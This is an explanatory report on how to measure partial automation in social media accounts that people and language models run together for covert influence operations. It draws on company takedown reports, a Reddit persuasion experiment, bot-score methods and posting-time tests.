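# Measuring partial automation in accounts run jointly by humans and language models

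## What partial automation means and who can observe it

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Much of the work is done through social media accounts, which post, reply to strangers and repeat one another until a view looks more popular than it is. Researchers and platforms long sorted such accounts into people and bots. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this much harder because a model can write every post for an account that a person otherwise runs by hand. Software can also run an account whose posts were written by a person. Partial automation covers everything between fully manual and fully automatic accounts. Measuring it means estimating how much of an account's work a machine does, usually without access to the people or software involved.

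Companies that look for influence operations leave automation out of their definitions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Meta uses a related category, coordinated inauthentic behavior, which requires coordination toward a strategic goal with fake accounts at the center. An operation can therefore be entirely manual, and a bot need not belong to one. For example, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) mentions a Twitter account that only posts every hour in imitation of Big Ben.

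### Bots, sockpuppets and hybrid accounts

A bot, in the strict sense, is an account whose actions software carries out without a person acting each time. Many authors use the word more loosely. Yang and colleagues include accounts that algorithms control "completely or in part". *Exploring social bots* (2024) includes any account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others, but does not specify how much automation is enough.

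Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, traced much of the confusion about bots to the history of the word. They found people using "bot" for web crawlers, chatbots, spam programs, automated social media accounts, and fake accounts that people ran by hand. For example, bots are often said to generate more than half of web traffic, but that estimate mostly covers crawlers and similar programs, which don't interact with anyone on social networks. Gorwa and Guilbeault proposed "social bot" for the automated social media account and "sockpuppet" for a fake identity under manual control. They also recommended asking how an account works, what it does and what its owner uses it for, starting with whether any software is involved, since in one experiment they cite, the researcher operated the so-called bots by hand.

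A hybrid account is one whose work a person and software share. The older literature calls it a cyborg, and *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual definition, a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". The paper's typical case was a Twitter user who wrote some tweets himself and ran a small program that posted headlines from his favorite news channel. To build a reference set, the researchers read through accounts by hand, usually checking 60 tweets or more, until they had 2,000 each of humans, bots and cyborgs. They counted an account as a cyborg if its log held evidence of both human and automatic activity. They discarded the accounts they could not decide on, so the hardest cases never entered the data. The DISARM Framework, a catalog of influence techniques, has a narrower description in its entry *Create Cyborg Accounts*,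 which covers only accounts that mostly act as bots and that a person takes over from time to time.

Gorwa and Guilbeault objected that nobody had stated how much automation turns a human into a cyborg, or how much human intervention turns a bot into one. It was unclear, for example, whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets with an ordinary publishing tool, or a broadcaster whose account posts automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. They concluded that the distinction between social bots, cyborgs and sockpuppets depends on a threshold that nobody has determined. Six years later, *Exploring social bots* still treated the threshold as an unresolved difficulty.

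Language models have made the objection stronger. In the news-feed example, each tweet comes from either the person or the program, so a patient reader could count the tweets from each. With a language model, the two sources mix within a single post, and they can also mix at steps that leave no text behind. Anyone setting a threshold must first define the quantity it applies to.

### Six stages of running an account

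Running an account involves choosing targets (which topics to raise, whose posts to answer), drafting text, editing or translating it, approving it, posting it, and reporting the results to whoever is in charge. This breakdown follows an idea from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which treats automation as a separate decision for each function of a system, such as gathering information or carrying out an action.

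If each of the six stages is done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to run an account. One is fully manual, one is fully automatic, and the other 62 are partially automated. Real arrangements are more complicated because people and software can share a stage.

Two operations that companies exposed in August 2026 show how different the subsets can be. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who were promoting a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. They wrote their requests in Russian, and the model drafted posts and replies, mostly in English, for several social networks. One operator also repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts from a set of Telegram channels. The model therefore did drafting, language work and reporting, but it did not write the institute's articles. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI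 sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI did not describe any automatic posting.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the other case. A commercial operation in Israel connected its fake accounts to an AI platform's API. A model wrote comments to suit each context, and automated accounts posted them in bulk under the operation's main pages to make those pages look popular. Software drafted and posted the comments, while people built the brands that the comments promoted.

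The roles can also be reversed, with a model writing the content and a person posting it. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, describe campaign apps that send supporters AI-written captions, tailored to each person's background and tone, to post on their own accounts. The organizer's software can also pick the divisive issue of the day. Because each account belongs to a real citizen who posts in the normal way, the hand-labeling rules of Chu and colleagues would probably have classed these accounts as human. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), many campaigns now have models generate material in bulk while people select, edit and publish it.

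### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"How automated is this account?" can mean at least four things:

- the probability that the account is a bot, given what an observer knows;
- its AI share, the fraction of its posts whose text came from a language model;
- the editing extent of a given post, meaning how far a model changed or wrote it;
- its autonomy, meaning how many of its decisions (what to answer, what to say, when to post) happen without a person.

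If a model drafts 60 of an account's 100 posts in a month, and the owner writes the other 40 and reads all 100 before publishing them herself, the account's AI share is 60%. Its autonomy is close to zero, and anyone who knew these facts would also put the probability that it is a bot close to zero. The Big Ben account is certainly a bot, and no person decides when it posts, but its AI share is zero because no language model writes its text.

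AI share is ambiguous when posts vary in editing extent. Suppose the owner wrote the other 40 posts in Russian and had a model translate them. The model chose the English words, but the posts' claims are all hers. Her AI share is either 60% or 100%, depending on how much machine involvement makes a post count as AI text, so two analysts can report different numbers for the same account without either making a mistake.

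Autonomy has the clearest theory behind it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels correspond to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper separates autonomy from capability, so a very able system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. For a social media account, the important step is from approver to observer, where the person stops approving posts and only watches. A weakness of any such scale is that approval comes in degrees. Someone who clicks "approve" on 200 drafts without reading them would be classed as an approver, despite acting as an observer.

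### Why a bot score of 0.5 means doubt

Most published work on automated accounts relies on a bot score, a classifier's rating of how bot-like an account looks. Because of how it is calculated, this score does not measure how automated an account is, though people often read it that way.

Botometer, a tool that Indiana University researchers built for Twitter, is the best-known example. As Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, explain, the developers started from accounts already labeled human or bot and described each with over 1,000 features, such as the account's age or the number of adjectives in its tweets. An algorithm derived many decision rules from these examples. To score a new account, the tool collects its 200 most recent tweets and tweets that mention it, and each rule then classes the account as closer to the bots or to the humans. The score, between 0 and 1,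 reflects how many rules came out on each side. (The version they describe pools several sets of rules for different types of bot, but still returns a number on the same scale.)

A score near 0.5 therefore means that the rules are split. A person with odd posting habits could get such a score, and so could a script that publishes text a person wrote. A half-automated account might also score near 0.5, but it could equally score 0.2 or 0.9, depending on which half of the work the software does. An account at 0.7 looks more bot-like than one at 0.3, but Yang and colleagues warn that it is wrong to call the first "70% bot" or to give it a 70% chance of being a bot.

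The misreading still appears in research. Pastor-Galindo, Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez (2021), in *BOTTER*, studied Twitter before the 2019 Spanish general election. They treated accounts in the middle band of scores as semi-automated and suggested that these were potentially more threatening than fully automated ones. If the middle band mostly holds accounts the classifier could not clearly label as human or automated, the result concerns ambiguous accounts and may have little to do with hybrid ones.

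Turning a score into a probability takes an extra ingredient, the share of bots in the population. Call that share π. Let B be the fraction of bots that score at or above some cutoff, and H the fraction of humans that do. Bayes' rule then gives

P(bot | score at or above the cutoff) = πB / (πB + (1 − π)H).

Botometer reports such a figure as the "complete automation probability". In an example from Yang and colleagues, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 90%. If π is 15%, the value that the tool assumes, scores that high must be 51 times as common among bots as among humans. If only 2% of the accounts in a study are bots, the same ratio gives a probability of 51%. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports that the 15% came from accounts classified by an earlier version of Botometer, and that nobody had checked those classifications by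 hand. Even with the right π, the result is only the chance that an account is automated, and it doesn't show which stages the software handles.

### What each observer sees

Outside researchers work from public data. According to *Beyond Content* (2026), posts, comments and timestamps are now the main data for detection models. Gorwa and Guilbeault write that academics lack IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), sign-in emails, and browser fingerprints (combinations of settings that identify a particular browser).

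A platform holds all of those. It can also tell whether a post came through its app or its API, and in its own app it could record whether someone typed or pasted the text. Meta attributes its 2026 takedowns to behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and reports that these still work against operations that use AI. But a careful operator can disguise an IP address, and the platform can't see text being written in another application, so a pasted paragraph could have come from a chatbot, a colleague or a notes app.

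A model provider, the company that runs a language model, can see the part of an operation that the platform misses. OpenAI could read the Russian operators' instructions to hide linguistic clues to their nationality, and it could rule out its own models, but not others, as the source of the institute's articles. Meta found AI-generated profile photos and videos of nonexistent analysts in the same network, while OpenAI's description of what its users generated includes posts, replies and logos but no video. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran political personas on openly downloadable models small enough for consumer hardware, where no company receives the requests. A provider's records are therefore best read as a minimum for an operation's AI use.

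The views can be combined when companies talk to each other, and Meta found the Burke network on its own services after OpenAI shared information. Set against the six stages, the three positions look roughly like this:

| Stage | Outside researcher | Platform | Model provider (own model only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Whose posts the account answers | Also what it searched for and viewed | Requests for topics or targets |
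| Drafting | Finished text | Finished text, perhaps typing or pasting | Prompts and drafts |
| Editing or translating | Traces in the finished text | Edits made in its own app | Requests to revise or translate |
| Approving | Nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Posting | Time of the post | Login, device, app or API | Nothing, unless the model operates the account |
| Reporting results | Nothing | Visits to statistics pages | Requests for summaries |

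### Why human approval can be invisible

Approval is the hardest stage for any observer to see, and autonomy depends on it more than on any other stage. For example, a model might read a stranger's post, draft a reply and place it in a queue. In one setup, a person reads each draft and clicks to approve it, and software publishes it at the next scheduled time. In another, the software publishes without waiting for a click. Both setups have an AI share of 100%, but their autonomy is very different. An account's public record consists of its texts, their posting times and the posts they answer. If the person approves every draft unchanged and the schedule fixes the times, the two setups produce identical records, so collecting more posts does not help distinguish them.

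Outsiders can detect a person who approves a model's drafts from public data only if that person rewords a draft or delays it long enough to disturb the posting schedule. Rejected drafts never appear. Posting volume sometimes limits how much a person could have reviewed. Someone who spends ten seconds on each draft can approve 360 an hour, so a single operator cannot be reading everything from a network that posts 5,000 comments an hour. This calculation requires the number of operators, which outsiders rarely know, and it is useless for one account that posts a few times a day.

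*Social Bots* (2017) reports a bot-network experiment in which automatic detection tools also could not significantly distinguish hybrid bots from human users.

A platform can better detect human approval of a post if the person logs in and publishes it from the platform's own app. If the person approves it in the operator's software, the platform receives the same automated request, and the model provider the same prompts, as they would without that approval. Only the operator's records show it. The approval can still carry legal weight, since Kunst and colleagues argue that under rules that recognize only humans and bots, sign-off by a real citizen lets AI-written propaganda pass as that citizen's own speech.

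## What takedown reports show about the division of labour

People who run covert accounts don't publish records of who chose, wrote, approved and posted what. The nearest substitute is the takedown report, in which a company publicly describes an operation it removed. A model provider can search social networks for the text its model returned to the operators. If a post matches that text word for word, researchers don't have to estimate whether a model wrote it. Takedown reports are therefore the closest thing available to ground truth for checking measurements.

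OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 covert influence operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). People and models shared the work from early on. In May 2024, none of the operations that OpenAI had disrupted relied on AI-generated content alone. The operators combined it with other material, which Ben Nimmo of OpenAI called "mixing the two" (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes scammers and hackers who similarly added AI to their existing ways of working. The cases differ mainly in which tasks people gave the model.

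### Twelve cases, stage by stage

The table below shows who was described as doing the work at each of the six stages of running an account in twelve documented cases. "Model" means that the company or researchers involved described a language model doing work at that stage, "person" means they described people doing it, "both" means they described both, and a question mark means they described neither. Years are when the cases became public.

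Two conventions settle most of the doubtful cells. If an operator writes prompts in Chinese and receives comments in English, the model counts as having done the translation as well as the drafting. If the prompt names the subject or the target, a person counts as having chosen it, even when the model supplied everything else.

| Case | Choosing targets | Drafting | Editing or translating | Approving | Posting | Reporting results |
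|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2Z: comments praising Azerbaijan (2024) | ? | Model | Model | ? | ? | ? |
| Influence-as-a-service: over 100 accounts run for clients (2025) | Model | Model | ? | Model (images) | Model | ? |
| Zurich experiment: undisclosed AI comments on Reddit (2025) | ? | Model | ? | Person | ? | ? |
| High Five: comments praising the Philippine president (2025) | Model | Model | ? | ? | ? | Model |
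| Sneer Review: pro-China posts with staged replies (2025) | ? | Model | Model | ? | ? | Model |
| No Bell: pro-Russian articles for African news sites (2026) | Person | Model | Both | Person (some articles) | ? | ? |
| Fish Food: posts for Russia-linked X and Telegram accounts (2026) | Person | Model | Model | ? | ? | ? |
| Data Center Bandwagon: Chinese comments on US power prices (2026) | Person | Model | Model | ? | ? | Model |
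| Tech and Tariffs: Chinese comments on US trade policy (2026) | Person | Model | Model | ? | ? | Model |
| International Burke Institute: a supposed think tank (2026) | ? | Both | Model | ? | ? | Model |
| Dark Clark: Russian fakes and a front organization in Latin America (2026) | ? | Both | ? | ? | ? | Model |
| Bogus Bylines: Iranian articles under invented authors (2026) | ? | Model | Model | ? | ? | Model |

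Of the 72 cells, 35 are marked unknown. Who or what did the posting is unknown in eleven of the twelve cases, and who or what approved the posts is unknown in nine. Every case lists a model under drafting, partly because companies that run language models published eleven of the twelve.

The codes don't record how much of the work a model did. A model drafted nearly all of the comments that OpenAI tied to A2Z but only a minority of Dark Clark's material, yet their entries under drafting differ by one word.

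### Writing and translating

The A2Z operation used a model for an unusual amount of its language work. *Operation "A2Z"* (OpenAI, 2024) describes API users who generated biographies for invented people, then had the model analyze other users' posts and draft and proofread replies in many languages. OpenAI found about 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook and suspected that there were more. Some of them argued with real people, using replies the model wrote. OpenAI judged that an operation of this size would probably once have needed a large team of trolls, so the model seems to have done work that would otherwise have required more staff.

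OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) connects High Five to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operator worked in stages, first having ChatGPT analyze posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then asking for bulk comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels that the operation also ran. The entry under choosing targets is "model" because ChatGPT suggested the themes, although a person presumably still decided which politicians to help.

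OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes an operation that used ChatGPT to generate both posts and the reactions to them. A "main" account would post a comment, and a series of other accounts would reply. For one TikTok video, ChatGPT had generated the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in OpenAI's screenshot. An analyst who treated those comments as public reaction would have been measuring the operation's own output.

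The operators behind the two Chinese clusters left the writing to the model but gave it specific instructions. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators of Data Center Bandwagon started from a regional newspaper's reporting on a power grid operator's auction prices. They told ChatGPT to blame data centers and AI for the rising costs, and fake accounts posing as Americans posted the results. For Tech and Tariffs, the operators requested set numbers of comments with character limits, and specified that cartoons could show President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

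The Data Center Bandwagon group also asked for insulting comments about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. A refusal changes the division of labour because the job then goes to a person or another company's model, and the provider can't see which.

### Reports to the boss

Models also did paperwork in seven of the twelve cases. The Sneer Review operators had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. High Five's operator used it to write sales pitches, with statistics, for the covert commenting service. The Burke Institute's Telegram summaries also count as paperwork.

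OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers Dark Clark together with Bogus Bylines. In Dark Clark, Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write to an unknown superior about their work. They appear to have controlled a body called the Social Research Center through a fake persona, "Mia Clark". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the center recruited people in Latin America who did research in good faith, and that much of what it published was their own original work. For the public side of the campaign, the model produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, among other things. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that AI fakes made up a minority of the workload.

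So the provider had a detailed view of an operation in which people wrote much of the published text. Many of those people didn't know they were part of an influence operation, so "person" in the table covers different roles. An approver who understands the campaign's purpose and a researcher who believes in the center's stated mission both contribute human labor, but only the approver controls the campaign.

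Internal reports are useful evidence because they describe work that never passed through the model, but staff also use them to try to impress a superior. OpenAI found that the Dark Clark operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned readers not to take the operators' claims of impact at face value.

Claims about staffing need the same caution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The claim that the effort involved hundreds of human operators, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models comes from those status reports. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports, which supports their general account but doesn't confirm the headcount.

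### When the model decides

The commercial operation in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) has the highest autonomy in the table. Its operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and gave each account a persona with its own politics. Claude, Anthropic's model, determined whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. It also wrote the responses, created prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts.

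A person set the clients' objectives, but the model made most of the lower-level decisions that define autonomy. Anthropic described such users as orchestrating their systems "semi-autonomously", which could mean that a person approves every action or checks in once a week.

Most of these decisions leave little or nothing for a text detector to analyse. A like contains no text, and a decision to ignore a post leaves no trace. Suppose a woman writes every post on her account but lets a model choose what the account likes and shares. Her AI share is zero, so a study that looked only at her posts would class her as an ordinary user, even though software makes most of the account's decisions.

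### Two glimpses of human approval

The clearest evidence about approval comes from a University of Zurich experiment. The research team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views, to measure how persuasive the comments were. The team did not tell the forum's users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the researchers' message to the moderators, in which they said they had written none of the comments but had "manually reviewed each comment posted" to ensure that it was not harmful.

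Published counts of the experiment's comments vary in precision but are compatible. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the first news report, put the number at more than a thousand, and The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* put it at more than 1,700. Wizcazea's *AI bots broke Reddit rules in controversial persuasion test*, a weak source that restates 404 Media's reporting, gives an exact count of 1,783. The project lasted four months, from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a forum post about the story, puts the number of accounts at 34.

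These numbers make the claim of full review believable. The 1,783 comments work out to about 15 a day across all accounts, and 52 per account over the 120 days. At a minute each, one person could have read them all in about 30 hours.

404 Media called the accounts bots, but if a person checked every comment, they were hybrid accounts with an AI share of 100%. The researchers checked only for harm, and they approved comments in which the software posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor. A reviewer with a different idea of harm would have stopped these, so a record that a person approved a comment is of little use without the standard that person applied.

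Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), hiding their posts without notifying them, according to Administrata. It is unclear what the filters detected. They may have reacted to new accounts or odd posting habits, and they had no information about who wrote the text. The University of Zurich told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Outsiders therefore depend on the team's own account of how it reviewed drafts, and may never learn how many it rejected.

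*No Bell* offers a partial view of how people approved drafts in a real operation. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated articles and posts about African politics, and sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. Some of these instructions contained edits and detailed feedback on particular articles, so someone other than the user had read the drafts. Not every article was read carefully, though. A Ghanaian news site published one that was garbled because the dashes in ChatGPT's original were missing. The provider could see this only because it had the original to compare with the published version.

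### Why the posting column is nearly empty

The Fish Food case shows the limits of a provider's ability to trace generated text. OpenAI linked the ChatGPT users to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Investigators found exact matches for the generated comments on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar, but could not establish how the text had reached those accounts. The same accounts also seemed to post material that hadn't come from OpenAI's models.

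On one occasion the user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them online. A person might have rejected the seventh, or it might have been posted from an account that OpenAI missed or in an edited form that no longer matched. If a provider could tell these cases apart, the proportion of drafts that operators discard would directly measure human selection.

In other cases, the evidence about how posting was done is inconclusive. The Data Center Bandwagon group asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, but the request doesn't show that anyone ran the code. Trolling Stone was a campaign on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, whom *Rolling Stone Argentina* had described as the founder of a cult. A user in Pakistan involved in the campaign had received instructions that each fake account should post 20 times a day, a quota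 that could suit either hired workers or a scheduling program.

Platforms can fill in some of this column. Meta could describe the automatic posting in the Israeli commercial network because it happened on Meta's own services. But Meta's category of coordinated inauthentic behavior doesn't depend on AI, so the model's role is only one detail of such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic usually start investigating because of misuse of their models, and they routinely describe the model's role.

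### What a provider can rule out

OpenAI can rule out only its own models as the source of a post, so it loses track of operators who switch to another company's. After OpenAI banned the A2Z users in June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting for many weeks. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. A year later, OpenAI linked the actor behind A2Z to the influence-as-a-service operation that Anthropic had exposed. Two rows of the table therefore probably describe the same actor, one based on OpenAI's records and the other on Anthropic's.

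The Burke Institute report has the same problem in its headings. OpenAI separated the operation's "AI activity" from its "Non-AI activity" and put the institute's website under the second heading. That heading fits the articles copied from elsewhere, but "not OpenAI" would be more accurate for the site's reports on individual countries, because OpenAI stated only that its own models had not generated them. Some of the site's articles seemed to be machine translations of a Slavic-language draft. One called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

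The case of the user who described "cyber special operations" shows how much of a campaign a provider's records can miss. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. If the user had not returned with the report, OpenAI's records would have contained only the refused request. The user's reports also mentioned locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

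Bans can push operators toward open-source models. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that the company had seen actors move to such models when its safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. He was discussing state surveillance, but influence operations can do the same.

The table's "model" cells are more reliable as ground truth than its "person" cells. A match between a prompt's output and a public post is strong evidence that a model wrote the post. Text that an operator pasted into a prompt, or that was posted online without a match, may have come from a person or from a model the provider has no records for.

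### Which operations get caught

Takedown reports cover only operations that somebody noticed and a company chose to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes a section on influence operations, describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company found rather than typical misuse. Selecting cases for novelty will overrepresent unusual uses of AI.

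Detection also biases takedown reports toward operations that rely heavily on AI. OpenAI argued that A2Z was unusually vulnerable because it used AI at so many steps that one ban disrupted many parts of the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Dark Clark operators had used AI as a shortcut "but in this case it helped get them caught". An operator who writes everything by hand leaves no prompts for a provider to find. OpenAI learned of No Bell through a lead from Meta, and such referrals are one of the few ways a light user of AI could appear in the reports.

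Light use is also harder to recognize as abuse. OpenAI places a meaningful share of threat activity in a gray zone of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website, and it looks for patterns across many requests. A person who runs three covert accounts and occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up a sentence would look much like any other customer. Hybrid accounts run mostly by humans are probably the most underrepresented in the published cases.

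The cases can therefore show that an arrangement exists, but not how common it is. Seven of the twelve operations in the table used a model for internal reports, but this does not mean that 58% of all influence operations do.

### Proportions without a common scale

None of the published reports in the table gives an AI share for a single account, meaning the proportion of its published posts that were AI-generated. OpenAI writes of a "main use" or "the majority of cases", but these phrases usually describe proportions of users' requests to ChatGPT. Internal reports could therefore be the main use of ChatGPT in Dark Clark while making up none of the public campaign.

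The most precise figure in any of these reports is OpenAI's finding that 34 of the 36 Burke Institute articles it sampled were copies. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would be about 82% to 98%, but OpenAI didn't describe it as random. The figure also excludes the social media posts that OpenAI's model wrote.

A provider could produce a comparable number for AI use by counting everything an already identified account posted in a month and publishing the fraction that matched its model's output. Edited drafts and text from other models would make the fraction too low, but researchers could still use it as a lower limit to test their own estimates.

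Anthropic's 2026 report instead tries to assess "uplift", meaning how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. Uplift depends on what the operators could have done unaided. A fluent writer who has a model write all her posts might gain little from it, while an operator with poor English could gain a lot from having a model correct a few sentences.

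The only number OpenAI applies across cases is a rating on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation's content spread, from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). As OpenAI uses the scale, Category One is activity on one platform with no sign of breakout, Category Two is activity on several platforms with little uptake by real people, Category Three is some spread to real people on several platforms, and Category Four means that mainstream media carried the material.

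Dark Clark received a Category Five rating, the first that OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted. The operators said they used a fake email address in May 2026 to pose as a regional education authority in Lima and tell schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press reported on it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. The rating is based on where the story spread, and would be the same whether a person or a model had written the email.

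Ranking the cases by their rating would give the wrong order for how automated they were. A2Z used a model for personas, replies and proofreading, but it reached only the top of Category Two, and the largest following that OpenAI found on X for any of its accounts was 222. In Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to refine long articles published under seven invented names and to generate batches of comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The articles could draw on the audiences of the outlets that ran them, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

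Even measures of reach are unreliable when an operation produces its own engagement. Two Sneer Review videos on TikTok collected 25,000 likes between them, and the main account's tweets typically got around 10,000 views each. Because the network had written many of the comments itself, OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three only if those figures were authentic.

Fish Food comes closest to a controlled test of whether AI writing affects reach, because the six tweets that OpenAI found from a single batch had the same author, prompt and degree of AI involvement. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57, a ratio of over 2,600. The first was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the second by an account with 827. They got roughly 0.25 and 0.07 views per follower, a difference of less than a factor of four.

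## Estimating automation from posting times and behaviour

Takedown reports rarely establish how posts went online, but posting leaves more public evidence than any other stage because every post has a timestamp. The pattern of those times can show what triggered the posts, such as a person pressing a button, a scheduler reaching 9:00, or a program that replies whenever someone mentions the account. It shows much less about who wrote them. Suppose a woman writes 14 posts herself on a Sunday evening and schedules them for 9:00 and 21:00 on each day of the following week. Her posts will be 12 hours apart, but her AI share will be zero. If she instead copied each post from a chatbot whenever she had a free moment, her AI share would be 100%, but her timing would look like any busy person's.

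### Early tests for regular posting

Chu and colleagues, whose 2012 classifier sorted Twitter accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs, combined a timing test with a spam detector and information about the account. The timing test used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of values is. *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) explains the general approach. An analyst takes the gaps between an account's consecutive tweets, sorts them into bins by length, and computes

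H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the fraction of gaps in bin i. If eight gaps all fall in one bin, the entropy is 0. If they fall in eight different bins, it is 3 bits. People should have high entropy and bots low entropy.

The same paper describes a test by Zhang and Paxson that uses the minute of the hour at which each post appears, instead of the gaps between posts. A person's posts should spread evenly over the hour, so someone who has posted 120 times should have about 10 posts in each of the twelve five-minute slots. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the slots. An account whose scheduler always posts on the hour scores 1,320, while an account whose posts are equally likely to fall in any slot would score above 20 less than 5% of the time.

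The entropy of the gaps between posts depends on how the analyst chooses the bins. Four gaps of 58, 59, 61 and 62 minutes probably come from a slightly imprecise hourly script. With bins one minute wide, their entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four gaps. With bins running from 0 to 60 minutes and from 60 to 120, it is 1 bit. If the analyst rounds each gap to the nearest hour, it is 0.

Automated accounts can also post irregularly. *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter* (2011) found that some automated retweeting came at fixed intervals and some in bursts, with many gaps of zero seconds. Short observation periods hide both patterns. *Broker Bots* (2014) compared accounts using only their tweets about a single event, such as the Boston Marathon bombing, and found that bots and busy people had similar average gaps between tweets and similar variation in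 those gaps. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (2021) studied accounts known to come from a black market for retweets. The high proportion of retweets and the timing of successive retweets of the same post clearly indicated bots, but several other activity measures contradicted common assumptions about bots.

### Accounts that flip between bot and human

Hybrid accounts are even harder to classify. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that any human engagement is enough to make classifiers based on account features unreliable. Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024), in *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*, tried to use this weakness to detect hybrid accounts. They reasoned that if an account alternates between manual and automatic use, a bot detector's classification of it should change.

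They used English-language tweets about the coronavirus pandemic and the US elections, collected between April 2020 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For each topic they had data from six separate months, and they kept only the accounts that appeared in all six. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Split an account's tweets by day, and score each day with BotHunter, a classifier that gives 0 to accounts that look human and 1 to accounts that look like bots.
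2. Label the account a bot on days when it scores 0.70 or more, and a human on other days.
3. Count a "flip" whenever the label differs from the previous day's.
4. Call the account a cyborg if it flips at least three times and its score changes by at least 0.10, on average, when it flips.

This gave 357,031 cyborgs among 2,251,974 accounts in the coronavirus data (15.85%), and 199,674 among 934,978 in the election data (21.36%).

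Ng and colleagues are inconsistent about the definition. They give the minimum as "at least" three flips in one place and "more than" three in another, and the counting period as either a month or the whole year of data. *Cyborgs for Strategic Communications on Social Media*, Ng's plain-language summary, also gives both minimums. The published results match "more than three", since 84.14% of the coronavirus accounts flipped three times or fewer, which leaves 15.86%. If three flips were enough, the proportion would be 24.24%, or about 546,000 accounts instead of 357,000. The score-change requirement must have excluded almost no accounts, because the number of flips alone produces the published percentages.

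Ng and colleagues also derived the thresholds from the data, setting them at roughly the 75th percentile, where the number of accounts with more flips starts to taper off. A rule like this flags a large minority of almost any population. Even among a million people who had never used automation, it would flag those whose scores fluctuated most.

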